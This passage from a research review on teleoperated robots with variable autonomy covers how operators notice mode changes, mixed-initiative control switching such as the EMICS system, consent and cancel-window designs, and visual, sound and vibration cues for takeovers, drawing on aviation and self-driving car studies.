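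Eye tracking gives a similar figure. Sarter (2024), in *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reviews a 2006 experiment by Björklund and colleagues. The mode changed 418 times over 12 simulated flights. Pilots looked at the annunciator within 10 seconds for 47% of the changes, after 10 to 20 seconds for 13%, and not at all for 40%. The 40% seems to be an average across the two pilots in a crew, since the one flying checked 56% of changes and the one monitoring checked 65%. The share that both missed was therefore probably lower, but a robot operator usually has no second person watching.

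Rosenkrans notes that the FAA recommends boxing or flashing the name of a newly engaged mode for a short period, such as 10 seconds. In Björklund's experiment, a 10-second flash would have ended before the slowest 13% of glances. An operator on the radio for a minute would miss it. A highlight that stayed until the operator responded would avoid this, but would give the operator one more thing to do.

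Pilots were no more likely to check the 171 changes that the automation made than the 247 they made themselves, even though they might have good reason not to check their own. Automatic changes can be easy to miss. Rosenkrans quotes a Boeing 737 captain whose autopilot left its heading mode when the aircraft hit another plane's wake. Neither pilot noticed, and they had strayed about 70 degrees off course by the time air traffic control corrected them.

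In a study published in 2007, Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens put false mode names on the annunciator display. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes the set-up. Twenty Boeing 747-400 pilots from two US airlines flew a one-hour simulated trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles while a tracker recorded their eye movements. Three times, the annunciator showed a mode that didn't belong in that phase of flight, although the aircraft kept behaving normally.

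The pilots spent 2.5% of their time looking at the annunciator, in glances that averaged 0.40 seconds, compared with 0.60 seconds for other parts of the same display. That is nearly four glances a minute, divided among the modes for speed, direction and height. Between 10 and 12 of the 20 pilots looked at each of the three false mode names, but only one pilot noticed that one of the names was wrong, and nobody noticed the other two.

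Pilots looked at the annunciator more in other experiments in Sarter's review. In one they spent 4.7% of the time looking at it, and in another at least one of the two pilots was looking at it for about 12% of the flight. The false names may also exaggerate the problem. Pilots concentrated on speed, height and attitude, which were all normal, so they had little reason to doubt the name shown, and nothing bad happened when they ignored it.

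A different event in the same study did have consequences. After a change of cruising height, the autopilot entered a mode called VNAV ALT, in which it would not start the descent by itself. Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that four of the 20 pilots made sure the autopilot was in the right mode before the descent was due. Nine looked at the words "VNAV ALT" and did nothing, and the other seven did not look. Many pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised. A brighter label might have helped the seven who did not look, but the nine who did needed to know what it meant for the next few minutes of the flight.

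The aircraft's behaviour is not a reliable backup for the label either. *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett, 1995) describes a simulator experiment in which 12 airline pilots flew landing approaches in a mode that holds a chosen angle of descent. During one approach, an experimenter secretly switched to a mode that holds a chosen rate of descent, and the aircraft began to sink too fast. Ten of the 12 pilots did not detect this until they were well below the correct path. Rosenkrans, apparently describing the same experiment, gives the count as 11 and adds that the annunciator had displayed the mode changes normally.

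Most robots have far fewer modes than an airliner, so their operators should find the labels easier to understand, but they may not look at them. Airline pilots train to check the mode annunciator and call out changes, and they still miss many. A robot operator with less training and a second task will probably do no better with a small word in the corner of the screen. A border round the video, or a cue the operator can feel, would probably work better.

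A mode's label can also describe what the robot is doing. For a future cockpit, Boeing designers proposed cutting the number of modes to seven and naming them after what the aircraft does, such as "CLIMB" or "LEFT TURN". On the search robot, "DRIVING TO DOORWAY" would show the operator who is in control and what to expect. If the robot then sat still in the rubble, the operator could see at a glance that its behavior didn't match the label, whereas "AUTO" would be accurate whether the robot was driving or stuck.

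## Changes started by the operator, the robot or either

A coloured border can show that the robot is driving, but not whether the software may hand over the controls in the next minute or take them back afterwards. That depends on who has permission to change the mode. *Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics* (Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues, 2024), a review of 42 papers, reports that research on robots that vary their autonomy came to centre on who starts a change, why and when.

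The cues an operator needs depend on who can start the change. In *human-initiated* switching, only the operator can change the mode, so the operator needs to know when a change would help. In *robot-initiated* switching, the software changes the mode, so the operator needs notice of the change and a reason for it. In *mixed-initiative* switching, either can change the mode. Both then need to know who has control now, because each can act on out-of-date information. Jiang and Arkin (2015) call initiative mixed only when each team member has the authority to step in and seize control.

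### The same rubble under each arrangement

Suppose the search robot is driving itself when its tracks begin to slip, and the best response is for the operator to take over.

| | Only the operator may switch | Only the software may switch | Either may switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| What reveals the problem | The video or a condition cue, if the operator looks | A drop in speed or health score | Either of these |
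| Who decides | The operator | The software | Whichever acts first |
| What the operator needs from the display | Signs of trouble, then confirmation of the switch | Notice, the reason and the new mode | All of these, plus who has control now and who made the last switch |
| Where confusion can enter | Before the switch, if the operator is looking elsewhere | At the switch, if the operator is not ready | During and after the switch, if one side undoes what the other did |

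When only the operator can switch modes, the main risk is that the operator is busy, for example on the radio, and misses a needed switch. Confusion afterwards is less likely, since operators usually know which mode they have just selected. But if a slow connection leaves the old mode on the screen a second after the button press, the operator may press again and switch back.

When only the software can switch the level of autonomy, the operator may receive control while looking away and resting a thumb on the joystick. A similar problem stopped the Predator's engine when control moved to a lever that was in the wrong position.

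Under mixed initiative, where either the operator or the robot can change the mode, both may respond to the same problem at almost the same time. For example, the software may detect that the robot is slipping and switch to teleoperation a third of a second before the operator, who has also seen the problem, presses the button to take over. If a single button toggles between the modes, that press returns control to the robot, and the operator pushes the joystick without realising it is inactive. Separate buttons for taking and giving control would prevent this, because pressing "take control" would have no effect if the operator already had it.

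### How the expert-guided switcher decides

Chiou and colleagues built a mixed-initiative switcher called EMICS, short for Expert-guided Mixed-Initiative Control Switcher. Its "expert" is the planner described earlier, which supplies an ideal speed. EMICS compares this with the robot's actual speed towards its goal and keeps a running average of the difference:

E(new) = 0.06 × e + 0.94 × E(old)

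Here e is the latest error and E is the average. One bad reading hardly changes E, but a long series of them does.

The team set the weight of 0.06 and a threshold of 0.07 metres per second by replaying earlier runs in which only the operators could switch. They searched for the values that best reproduced when the operators had switched, penalising any predicted switch more than five seconds from a real one. EMICS is therefore tuned to match when operators switched, which is not necessarily when switching helped most, since some switches only reflected a preference for one mode.

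EMICS keeps the current mode if the average error is small or medium and switches to the other mode if it is large. However, it does not switch if the robot is reversing, because a large error then probably means that the driver is backing out of a tight spot.

The rules use *fuzzy logic*, which lets an error count as partly medium and partly large. On the published curves, "large" exceeds "medium" at about 0.074 metres per second. The team capped the error at 0.1 because the robot can only speed up by that much at a time. If the average starts at zero, a robot that stops completely would therefore trigger a switch after 22 updates, which would take about two seconds at ten updates a second or 22 seconds at one.

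The same rules apply whether the operator or the robot is driving. They detect when the current driver is doing badly, but not whether the other would do better. Chiou and colleagues explicitly assume that whoever receives control can fix the problem. That assumption fails for an operator who could be given control of a slipping robot while talking on the radio.

When EMICS switched modes, it played an aircraft engine-failure alarm, announced the new mode in a synthetic voice, and displayed a notice on the screen. These cues came after the change had happened, so the operator had no time to prepare for it or object to it.

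### Results in simulation

In the first experiment, 16 people drove a simulated Pioneer 3-DX, a small wheeled robot, through an arena and back. Twice in each run, noise in the laser scanner made the autonomous driving worse. At each of two other places, the operator had to compare ten pairs of three-dimensional shapes. The team told participants to give the shapes priority over the driving. Each person did one run with EMICS and one in which only the software could switch. The team compared these with runs the same people had done seven months earlier, when only the operator could switch.

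| Average per run | Operator only | Either | Software only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion time | 418.5 s | 374.2 s | 392.3 s |
| Time for one set of shapes | 40 s | 34.5 s | 33.2 s |
| NASA-TLX workload | 43.6 | 33.2 | 28.9 |
| Collisions | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Mode switches | 10.4 | 13.6 | 3.1 |

The differences in completion time were significant, but those in collisions were not. In both arrangements that let the software switch the level of autonomy, people compared the shapes about as fast as they did with no robot to look after (34 seconds). Most said they trusted EMICS to take over if necessary, and one remarked that even a neglected robot would "do something meaningful".

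The comparison with operator-only switching is hard to interpret. Everyone did the operator-only runs seven months earlier, in the same arena and with the same tasks, so practice could explain much of the 44-second gain in the mixed-initiative runs. EMICS also started only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches in those later runs, although a single switch could save half a minute if the robot would otherwise have stood idle while its operator compared shapes.

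The comparison between the other two arrangements is more reliable because the team varied the order of these two. People finished 18 seconds sooner when both they and the software could switch levels than when only the software could, although they reported slightly more workload. The software-only runs also show that the task needed few switches, since people finished sooner with about three switches a run than when they made ten of their own.

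The arena suited EMICS because the laser noise and the shapes never came at the same time, so one driver was always free to take over when the other was in difficulty. With the search robot, the rubble and the radio call can easily coincide.

### Results with a real robot

In the second experiment, 12 people drove a real Pioneer round a corridor and offices at the University of Birmingham. They searched for stuffed animals representing victims (a meerkat for a living victim, a teddy bear for a dead one) and read hazard signs. After each search area, they marked what they had found on a paper floor plan. An unmapped box narrowed one doorway, shiny surfaces disrupted the laser readings, and a weak WiFi signal in one office delayed both the commands and the display. This time everyone did all three kinds of run in varying order, so practice should not have favoured any of them.

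| Average per run | Joystick only | Operator may switch | Either may switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion time | 366.3 s | 327.9 s | 349.5 s |
| Errors on the floor plan | 1.42 | 0.83 | 1.5 |
| NASA-TLX workload | 38.9 | 25.9 | 29.9 |
| Mode switches | – | 9.1 | 15.1 |

Operator-controlled switching was significantly faster than driving by joystick alone. Mixed initiative did not differ significantly from either, so it did not repeat the advantage it had shown in simulation. With only twelve participants, the study could not rule out a moderate difference in either direction, but the switch counts may explain why the advantage was not repeated.

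### Fighting over the controls

Some of the switches were unwanted. The planner's route led to the centre of each office, but some operators drove closer to a hazard sign to read its letters. As the robot left the route, its speed error grew until EMICS switched to autonomous driving, and the robot set off for the centre of the room. The alarm and the voice accurately announced that the robot was now driving, but they gave the operator no way of knowing that the software had treated reading a sign as a failure to make progress.

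The operator then pressed the button to take control back and returned to the sign. EMICS still had the old goal, so the error began to build up again. Operators who were struggling to squeeze past the box had the same problem. Chiou and colleagues call this a *conflict for control*. Participants described the software as intrusive and said they felt unable to drive freely.

As a safeguard against rapid switching, EMICS reset the running average after every change and waited a couple of seconds before it could switch again. This did not prevent the conflicts. A pause spaces the switches out, but when it ends, the operator is still reading the sign and the plan still has the robot in the middle of the room.

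The counts fit this account. Runs with EMICS averaged six more switches than runs in which only the operator could switch. EMICS started 3.4 of the extra switches and operators started the other 2.6. Operators would have added about that many if they had reversed three in four of the software's switches, though averages cannot show which switches were responses to others. Runs with more software switches also took longer (correlation 0.68). The conflicts may have slowed people down, or EMICS may have switched more often for people who were already slow.

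### What operators lose when the software decides

*Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment* (Arie, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2025) measured situation awareness, which Chiou and colleagues did not. It compared human-initiated with robot-initiated switching in a simulated office. People either drove the robot remotely or monitored it while it drove, and had a second task throughout. When the robot started the switches, people were more efficient and reported less workload, but had worse situation awareness, than when they started the switches themselves.

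The speed and workload results agree with the simulated Pioneer runs, in which software-only switching was also faster and less demanding than operator-only switching. Bainbridge would have predicted the awareness result, because someone who has to decide when to switch has to keep watching. However, the study measured *perceived* awareness, which is how well people thought they understood the situation. Having to make the decisions could raise that feeling without improving their knowledge. The abstract gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the effects, so a designer cannot tell from it how much awareness would be lost for a given gain in speed.

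Better displays might recover some of the loss. *Transparency-Based Action (TBA) Model for a Simulated Teleoperated Mobile Robot* (2025) compared a more and a less transparent interface, again in a simulated office with both kinds of switching. More transparency improved performance and acceptance when the robot started the switches, but made little difference when the operator did. This is the most direct evidence that the right cue depends on who may switch. Operators who have just decided to take over don't need an explanation for the switch. This abstract also gives no sample size.

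### Reading the operator's intentions

One way to prevent conflicts is to give the software better information about the operator. Chiou and colleagues suggest predicting where the operator wants to go and detecting whether the operator is tired or busy with another task. The software could then leave control with an operator who is steering deliberately towards a sign, but take over from one who has turned to another task. *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (2022) presents a later switcher, HierEMICS, that uses information about the operator's state.

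Chiou and colleagues expect that the operator and the software will sometimes disagree, however much the software can infer, and suggest letting them negotiate. Rothfuß, Chiou and colleagues (2022) developed the idea in *A Negotiation-Theoretic Framework for Control Authority Transfer in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*.

### Asking for consent

The simplest form of negotiation is a consent rule, where one side asks for a change of control, which happens only if the other agrees. This corresponds to level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer acts if the human approves. A consent rule would have prevented the trouble at the hazard sign, because the software would have offered to drive, the operator would have refused, and the robot would have stayed where it was.

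A rule that software must get the operator's consent before it changes the level of autonomy fails when the operator can't answer. If the radio link drops while the operator is driving, the software can't send a request or receive a reply, and under a strict rule the robot stays in the rubble with no driver. The same happens if the operator is hurt. Chiou and colleagues regard such cases as a reason to let software switch levels, so a consent rule needs an exception for them. The robot could take control after receiving no signal from the control station for a set time, and then do something limited, such as driving back to where it last had a connection.

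A busy operator is a less extreme but much more common case. Someone talking to a rescue team may take ten seconds to answer the robot's request to change the autonomy level, and the request itself interrupts them. If requests were frequent, people might also press "yes" without reading them.

### Giving the operator time to cancel

With a *cancel window*, the software announces that it will switch in a few seconds and goes ahead unless the operator objects. This is level 6 on the scale. A busy operator can let a sensible switch happen without doing anything.

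A cancel window suits switches to autonomous driving, but switches to teleoperation should require a positive response. An operator who doesn't respond may be occupied, which is a good reason for the software to take over if the operator has stopped driving, but a reason not to hand control to the operator. If the operator doesn't respond to a request to take control, the robot should stop and repeat the request.

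The robot can also keep moving during the window. The Pioneer's top speed in these experiments was 0.4 metres per second, so it could cover 2 metres in five seconds. At that speed, it would reach a stairwell 1 metre ahead in 2.5 seconds, halfway through the countdown. Asking for consent would not solve this, because the operator would have to notice the question, understand it and answer within the same 2.5 seconds.

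In an emergency like this, the software should stop the robot first and ask afterwards. The operator and the software can still disagree about who should drive next once the robot is safe. But a robot on loose rubble may keep sliding with its tracks locked, and an aircraft cannot stop at all. In these cases, the software has to act without permission and should immediately tell the operator what it did, why, and who has control now.

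### Showing who can switch

The screen can always show who may change the mode, so that the operator can read this beforehand and lose no time in an emergency. It might show "Robot may take over" or "Only you can switch" beside the mode label. An operator approaching the hazard sign would then at least know that the software could intervene. But the text helps only people who have read and remembered it, and airline pilots missed so many mode changes that many operators probably won't have done both.

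The display also has to show any change in permissions. EMICS cannot switch for a couple of seconds after each change, and a robot that has lost its link may have authority it normally lacks. If the software disables the joystick during an emergency stop, the screen should say so, or the operator may think the controls have broken, as the crew of the Manawanui did.

The display would be more useful with a control attached. An operator about to inspect a sign could press a "hold" button that stops the software from taking over for the next 30 seconds, while the screen shows the time left. Because the operator has refused consent in advance, the hold works even when the software would have had no time to request it. The hold should expire automatically in case the operator forgets it, and it should not block an emergency stop.

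## Announcing a change by sight, sound and touch

A five-second countdown gives an operator five seconds to object only if the operator sees it begin. People can read text only in the small area they are looking at, and a robot operator may be looking at a map, a notebook or another robot's video. Sarter argues in *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams* that airline pilots miss mode changes partly because designers increasingly rely on displays that pilots have to look at directly. Pilots can check such displays only one at a time, and they have no reason to check the right one when the mode changes without their command. An operator can notice a sound or a vibration while looking elsewhere.

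### Multiple resource theory

The usual argument for spreading cues across the senses comes from *multiple resource theory*, which holds that people have several partly separate supplies of attention, so two tasks interfere less when they draw on different ones. Wickens, in *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload* (2008), describes developing the theory from more than 50 studies of people doing two tasks at once.

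He divides attention along four dimensions. Perceiving and thinking use different resources from choosing and carrying out an action. Spatial tasks use different resources from tasks involving words, and hearing uses different resources from sight. Within sight, people use *focal vision* to read text and recognise symbols, and *ambient vision*, which covers the whole visual field, to sense movement and orientation.

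A simple version of the theory gives each pair of tasks a score from 0 to 8, where a higher score predicts more interference. Each task adds 0 points if it is automatic, 1 if it is easy and 2 if it is difficult. The pair gets another point for each of the four dimensions on which both tasks need the same resource.

The table shows the second part of the score for two tasks the search robot's operator might be doing when the mode changes. Tones, flashes and vibrations count as neither spatial nor verbal. Touch counts as a separate sense, although Wickens lists it among the things the model does not yet include.

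| Change cue | Overlap with comparing shapes on a screen | Overlap with listening to the radio |
|---|---|---|
| Line of text | 3 | 2 |
| Spoken message | 1 | 3 |
| Tone | 1 | 2 |
| Flash at the edge of vision | 2 | 1 |
| Vibration | 1 | 1 |

Every cue scores at least 1 because noticing any cue takes some perception. Speech is among the best cues for an operator whose eyes are busy, but the worst for one using the radio. Only vibration has the lowest score in both columns, which is the main theoretical reason for trying it.

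Designers can use the score to rank designs, but not to tell whether an operator will cope with any of them. In a driving simulator, a slightly modified version of the score accounted for 98% of the variation in how much a second task harmed drivers' responses to hazards, across nine combinations of road and task. It predicted lane keeping poorly, which Wickens attributes to its omission of ambient vision and to drivers protecting their lane keeping at the expense of everything else.

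The theory matters mainly when two tasks together demand more than a person can give. An operator with one slow robot and nothing else to do will probably notice any reasonable cue. Wickens adds that a sound can pull attention away from more important work. A tone announcing a mode change might therefore make the operator miss the end of a radio message.

### The mine-disposal experiments

The most direct evidence on change cues for robot operators comes from *Investigation of multi-modal interface features for adaptive automation of a human-robot system* (Kaber, Wright and Sheik-Nainar, 2006). Thirty-two people operated a simulated underwater robot that disposed of mines. Control switched between manual driving and supervisory control on a fixed schedule, so people had to adjust to changes they had not chosen. The researchers announced the changes with icons, with *earcons* (short sounds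 with set meanings), with both, or not at all.

People performed better with cues than without them, and combining icons and earcons supported situation awareness best. Han, Norton and colleagues (2021), in *Investigation of Multiple Resource Theory Design Principles on Robot Teleoperation*, add that combined cues significantly reduced the time people took to finish and that workload did not differ significantly between visual and combined cues.

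Combined cues may have an advantage because they give the operator two chances to notice a change. For example, an operator who misses 30% of icons and 10% of sounds will miss both only 3% of the time, if the misses are independent. This explanation is simpler than the idea that sight and hearing draw on separate supplies of attention, and it works even if they share one supply.

Even with cues, people temporarily lost some awareness after each change. This makes sense, because an icon and a sound can indicate who is in control but not where the robot is, what it was doing or what is in its way. The operator still has to work that out, and can't start early if the cue arrives with the change.

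The experiment was fairly small. If each person worked with only one kind of cue, each condition had eight people, enough to detect large differences but not to rank similar cues reliably.

A related master's thesis from North Carolina State University, *Auditory Cueing Effects on Human Performance with an Adaptive System* (2002), compared icons and earcons with speech. The cues signaled changes in control mode and task phase in a virtual-reality simulation of the same kind of task. Speech was best for warning people of changes, for maintaining their situation awareness and for overall performance.

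This is probably because people have to learn what an earcon means, whereas they already understand the words "manual control". But speech overlaps most with a radio conversation. EMICS announced each new mode in a synthetic voice, but its operators' other work was mostly visual, so those experiments did not test this conflict either. A short tone with a written message that stays on the screen may be better for an operator who talks for much of the mission.

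### Vibrations for changes nobody commanded

The strongest results for touch come from flight simulation. Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000) describes an experiment by Sklar and Sarter with 21 flight instructors, who averaged more than 600 hours of flying. The instructors flew a simulated modern airliner whose automation sometimes changed mode without a command. One third received only visual cues, one third only a vibration from a pager-like device on the wrist, and one third both.

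Pilots with only visual cues noticed 83% of the changes, while pilots in the two groups with vibration cues noticed nearly all of them. The vibration groups also responded about a second sooner to most events. For one event, they took about two seconds, compared with five for the visual group. Sarter reports that the advantage was greatest when pilots were busy managing the automation, as multiple resource theory predicts. The vibrations did not make pilots fly less accurately or miss more traffic.

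Each group had only seven pilots, but the difference between missing one change in six and missing almost none is large. The signal was also the right one, because it announced a mode change the operator had not requested.

A bigger concern is that the pilots may have been unusually alert, because spotting mode changes was one of their assigned tasks. This may be why the visual group did better than airline crews usually do with a mode panel. An operator who is not expecting a change is less likely to look at the screen, so a vibration might help them more. They might also feel a buzz on the wrist and not remember what it means.

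The experiment partly tested this second problem. A vibration on the inside of the wrist indicated one kind of change, and one on the outside indicated another. Pilots misread 7 of 168 vibrations, or about 4%. On a robot, the two signals might mean "you have control" and "the robot has control", and an operator who confused them could push the joystick in the wrong mode.

Sarter also describes an experiment with two cues at the edge of vision: a more conspicuous version of the normal mode display and a strip across the bottom of both monitors. Their colour showed which kind of change had occurred. Pilots noticed more changes than with the normal display and misidentified only one of 576, but they still missed a considerable number. Since pilots noticed vibration more often but identified changes better by colour, there is good reason to use vibration to draw the operator's attention and a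 coloured display to identify the new mode.

A follow-up experiment found that people are worse at detecting such visual cues against a moving background of similar colours. This is a weakness of the coloured border recommended earlier, because the video inside it moves whenever the robot does. A search robot's border should at least avoid the greys and browns of rubble. Stress can also narrow the area in which people notice things, although pilots seem to be less affected than most people.

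### An experiment in which sound made no clear difference

Han and colleagues tested multiple resource theory on a real Pioneer robot and found no clear benefit. Eleven people, eight of them first responders, drove the robot through rooms and a hallway to find four hidden threats. An aid pointed to the nearest threat with either a line on the display or a ping in stereo headphones that seemed to come from the threat's direction. Every 30 seconds, the system also gave people a sequence of five directions, as text or speech, to remember and enter on the controller.

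Every participant tried all four combinations. They took about eight minutes on average in each condition, and collisions and reported workload did not differ significantly, although the theory predicted better performance when one kind of information was visual and the other audible than when both used the same sense. The share of correct entries in the memory task did vary significantly across the four conditions (p = 0.044), but no two conditions differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons.

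The study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. With 11 people, a comparison of two conditions has an 80% chance of reaching significance only if the average difference is at least about 0.9 times the standard deviation of the individual differences. In addition, most people found all four threats in every condition, which left little room for improvement on that measure.

The choice of task may matter even more. Wickens applies the distinction between sight and hearing only to perception. People need the same mental resources to remember "left, up, up, right, down" whether they read it or heard it. Speaking the instructions instead of displaying them could therefore make them easier to take in, but not easier to remember.

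The signals also served a different purpose from a change cue, which has to attract the attention of someone who is not expecting it. The memory instructions arrived regularly, and people consulted the targeting aid throughout the search. Han and colleagues conclude that the theory may be a poor guide for regular information during a long task, but that sound may be more useful for infrequent alerts.

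Their experiment also moved information from one sense to another, whereas Kaber and colleagues' best condition added sound to an icon. Prewett, Johnson and colleagues (2010) reviewed earlier research in *Managing workload in human–robot interaction* and reported that adding a cue in another sense to a visual cue seems to help more than replacing the visual cue. They found sound particularly effective for speeding up responses to alerts, and they cite a review in which touch improved performance more than sound did when tasks were demanding.

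People in Han and colleagues' study responded differently to speech and text. Three typically did the memory task faster with speech, and one usually did better with text. Another did not respond to the memory task at all when both kinds of information were visual, possibly because of overload. An average over 11 people can hide such differences, so it may help to let operators choose how they receive routine information.

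### Vibrations that describe the surroundings

Vibration can also convey what is happening before a change. In *Buzz Buzz*, Pandey (2021) had people play the video game Fruit Ninja in a simulated self-driving car. Some received vibrations that indicated road and traffic conditions. They answered more questions about the situation correctly than people without the vibrations, looked up at the road less often, and seemed to play the game just as well. Such vibrations might reduce the loss of awareness that Kaber and colleagues found after each change, because the operator would already know something about the situation.

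As with the warnings in the Aalborg experiment, looking up less often is only an advantage while the vibrations are accurate.

In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) had 18 people monitor a simulated self-driving car and a simulated drone as other vehicles converged on them. A vest with 40 small motors indicated each hazard's position by where it vibrated. Participants used camera views alone, the vest alone, or both, and then rated their own awareness.

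| Average rating | Cameras only | Vest only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness, car | 21.3 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| Awareness, drone | 16.0 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| Workload, car | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Workload, drone | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.8 |

People rated their awareness significantly higher in both conditions with the vest than with the cameras alone, even though those with only the vest had no picture of the scene. Workload did not differ significantly between the three displays. People with only the vest may have felt well informed because it gave them a few simple facts and they could not see what it left out. Wang and colleagues note that the awareness questionnaire tends to reflect confidence, so Pandey's factual questions are stronger evidence that vibration helps.

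The experiment also does not show whether vibration is better than a visual cue at attracting attention. In every condition, a one-second sound announced that hazards were approaching, so the vest mainly added information about where they were. Pilot tests suggested that this information should be simple. Sweeping vibrations worked for a single hazard but confused people when there were several, so the team used short pulses at fixed points.

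### When the operator cannot rely on hearing

A design that relies on sound excludes some operators. *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss* (Chu, Lo and Huang, 2026) cites a study of more than 65,000 drivers of heavy vehicles, about 27% of whom had some hearing loss. The paper's own experiment tested takeover requests that used only sight and touch in a self-driving car.

Forty drivers did a visual task in a simulator while the car drove itself at 60 miles per hour. When roadworks blocked the lane, an image appeared, the seat vibrated, or both. The drivers then had to brake and steer into another lane. Half the drivers wore earplugs under headphones that played white noise.

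| Average result | Image | Vibration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reaction | 1.61 s | 1.65 s | 1.38 s |
| Start of steering | 2.50 s | 2.55 s | 2.13 s |

Drivers responded significantly faster to the combined cue than to either single cue. Blocking some drivers' hearing made no significant difference, unsurprisingly, since none of the cues used sound. Chu and colleagues caution that this result does not prove the two groups performed equally well.

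None of the participants reported hearing loss. People who have been deaf for years may scan their surroundings differently from someone who has just put in earplugs, so the study provides little direct evidence about them. It may be more relevant to a hearing robot operator who wears ear protection beside a generator.

The time saved matters much more in a car than on a slow robot. Drivers began steering 0.38 seconds sooner with the combined cue than with the image alone. In that time, a car at 60 miles per hour travels about 10 metres, and a Pioneer robot at 0.4 metres per second travels about 15 centimetres. For the robot's operator, the main benefit of adding a cue for a second sense is that they are less likely to miss the change.

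Chu and colleagues also varied the message. A simple alert gave no direction, an instruction indicated which way to steer, and an informative cue showed where another car was approaching. Drivers reacted fastest to the simple alert. The slowest reaction in the study was to instructions given by vibration alone, when drivers took 2.94 seconds to start steering. They probably hadn't had enough practice translating a pattern on the seat into a direction. A robot operator's vibrations should therefore have very few meanings, and the screen should provide any further detail.

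### The costs of a cue that is hard to ignore

The fastest cue in Chu and colleagues' study, a simple alert that combined an image with vibration, also led to the most abrupt driving. Peak acceleration averaged 9.1 metres per second squared, compared with about 8.1 when the same alert used only an image or only vibration, and 7.6 when an informative message used both. A sudden alert may startle people into acting before they have a plan, though the experiment did not measure startle. A startled robot operator might grab the joystick and reverse into a hole. A quiet tone that grows louder would be gentler, but it would bring a somewhat slower response.

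Strong cues can also be annoying. Pandey cites research in which drivers found warnings more urgent and, to a lesser extent, more annoying when they used more senses. Chu and colleagues point out that people may switch off alarms that irritate them. False alarms make the problem worse, but frequent correct alarms can be irritating too.

In the experiment with a real Pioneer, EMICS sounded its alarm about 35 times an hour, nearly six times the industry benchmark that Adnan cites. Over a long shift, operators might also *habituate*, or respond less to a signal because they have encountered it so often. Short experiments cannot show how quickly this happens. Chu and colleagues' participants received 18 takeover requests, all genuine, in three 15-minute drives, so they had good reason to stay alert.

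Matching the strength of the cue to the change can limit these drawbacks. Pandey suggests that cues about the surroundings should use one sense, so that drivers do not confuse them with takeover requests, which often use several. Similarly, a robot could use a soft tone and a new label to signal that it is taking over a routine drive, and add a vibration only when it needs the operator to take control. Using every available sense can also reduce performance, as it did in an experiment cited by Han and colleagues, where remote operators received directions through sight, sound and touch together.

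Sarter cites evidence that people detect a signal sooner when it comes through the sense they expect. An operator who has received a hundred visual messages and no vibrations may therefore be slow to respond to the first vibration. She also cites an experiment by Latorella in which people took longer to acknowledge an interruption during a listening task than during a visual one. They also started the interrupting task later when it came through a different sense from their current work. Switching a cue to another sense can make it easier to notice without making people respond sooner.

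Background noise and vibration can mask a cue. A generator can drown out a tone, and a moving vehicle can make a vibration hard to feel. Some of Chu and colleagues' participants had trouble feeling the seat vibrate, and the same setting seemed strong to some and weak to others. Operators could adjust the vibration's strength at the start of a shift, while wearing the gloves and coat they will work in.

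Pilots in Sklar and Sarter's experiment sometimes missed a vibration because they were using the arm with the device on it to work the controls. This is a problem for the vibrating joystick that Ruan and colleagues suggested. When the robot takes control from an operator who is steering, the operator may not feel the signal because the hand on the joystick is moving. When the robot gives control back, the operator may not be holding the joystick at all. A band on the other wrist would avoid both problems, as long as the operator is not using that hand for the radio.

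## How much warning an operator needs before taking over

To take control after a wristband buzzes, an operator on the radio has to notice the buzz, look at the screen, understand that the robot's tracks are slipping, decide to back out, and pull the joystick. The *time budget* is the time between the takeover request and the moment the operator must be in control. If the request comes when the robot is 6 metres from a stairwell and moving towards it at 1 metre per second, the budget is 6 seconds, however long those five steps take.

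### Takeover time and takeover quality

A loud tone helps an operator notice a warning sooner but does little to help them understand it. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles on takeovers in self-driving cars. They note that the time drivers need to get ready to steer hardly changes between situations, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. They therefore measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, usually turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10%.

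Drivers with very little time respond sooner but tend to overreact, so researchers measure takeover quality as well as response time. Some count a takeover as good if the car never comes close to a collision, but this can mislead because a driver can achieve it by braking uncomfortably hard. Liang and colleagues found 38 measures of how takeovers turned out and no agreed standard, which they say can lead studies to opposite conclusions.

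### Why most of the numbers come from cars

Some cars can drive themselves in set conditions but need the driver to take over when those conditions end. Carmakers and regulators have to decide how much warning to give these drivers, who may be reading or watching a film. Most adults can already drive, so researchers can test them in a simulator with little training. Robot research has produced far less data on how much warning operators need.

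The results do not transfer directly to remote robots. A driver who looks up sees the whole road and feels the car move, while a robot operator may see only what one camera shows. The video and the operator's commands are also delayed. Both differences should slow a takeover. But a robot on a flat floor can usually stop and wait, while a car that stops on a motorway is in danger from the traffic behind it.

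### How long drivers take

Liang and colleagues cite an analysis of 520 cases in which average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. In 1,143 takeovers in real cars, reported by four manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds. These drivers were probably test drivers watching the road, so the lower figure is a poor guide to how quickly someone busy with something else would take over.

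The review lists 23 factors that affect takeover time. Some, such as traffic, make the task harder, and others, such as tiredness, make the driver less able to do it. The table gives examples from three of the studies in the review.

| Comparison | Average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Young drivers, light or heavy traffic | 2.58 s or 3.52 s |
| Young drivers talking on the phone, light or heavy traffic | 2.76 s or 3.66 s |
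| Drivers who were reading, young or old | 3.61 s or 4.33 s |
| Drivers watching a video, visual request alone or with vibration | 2.42 s or 1.88 s |

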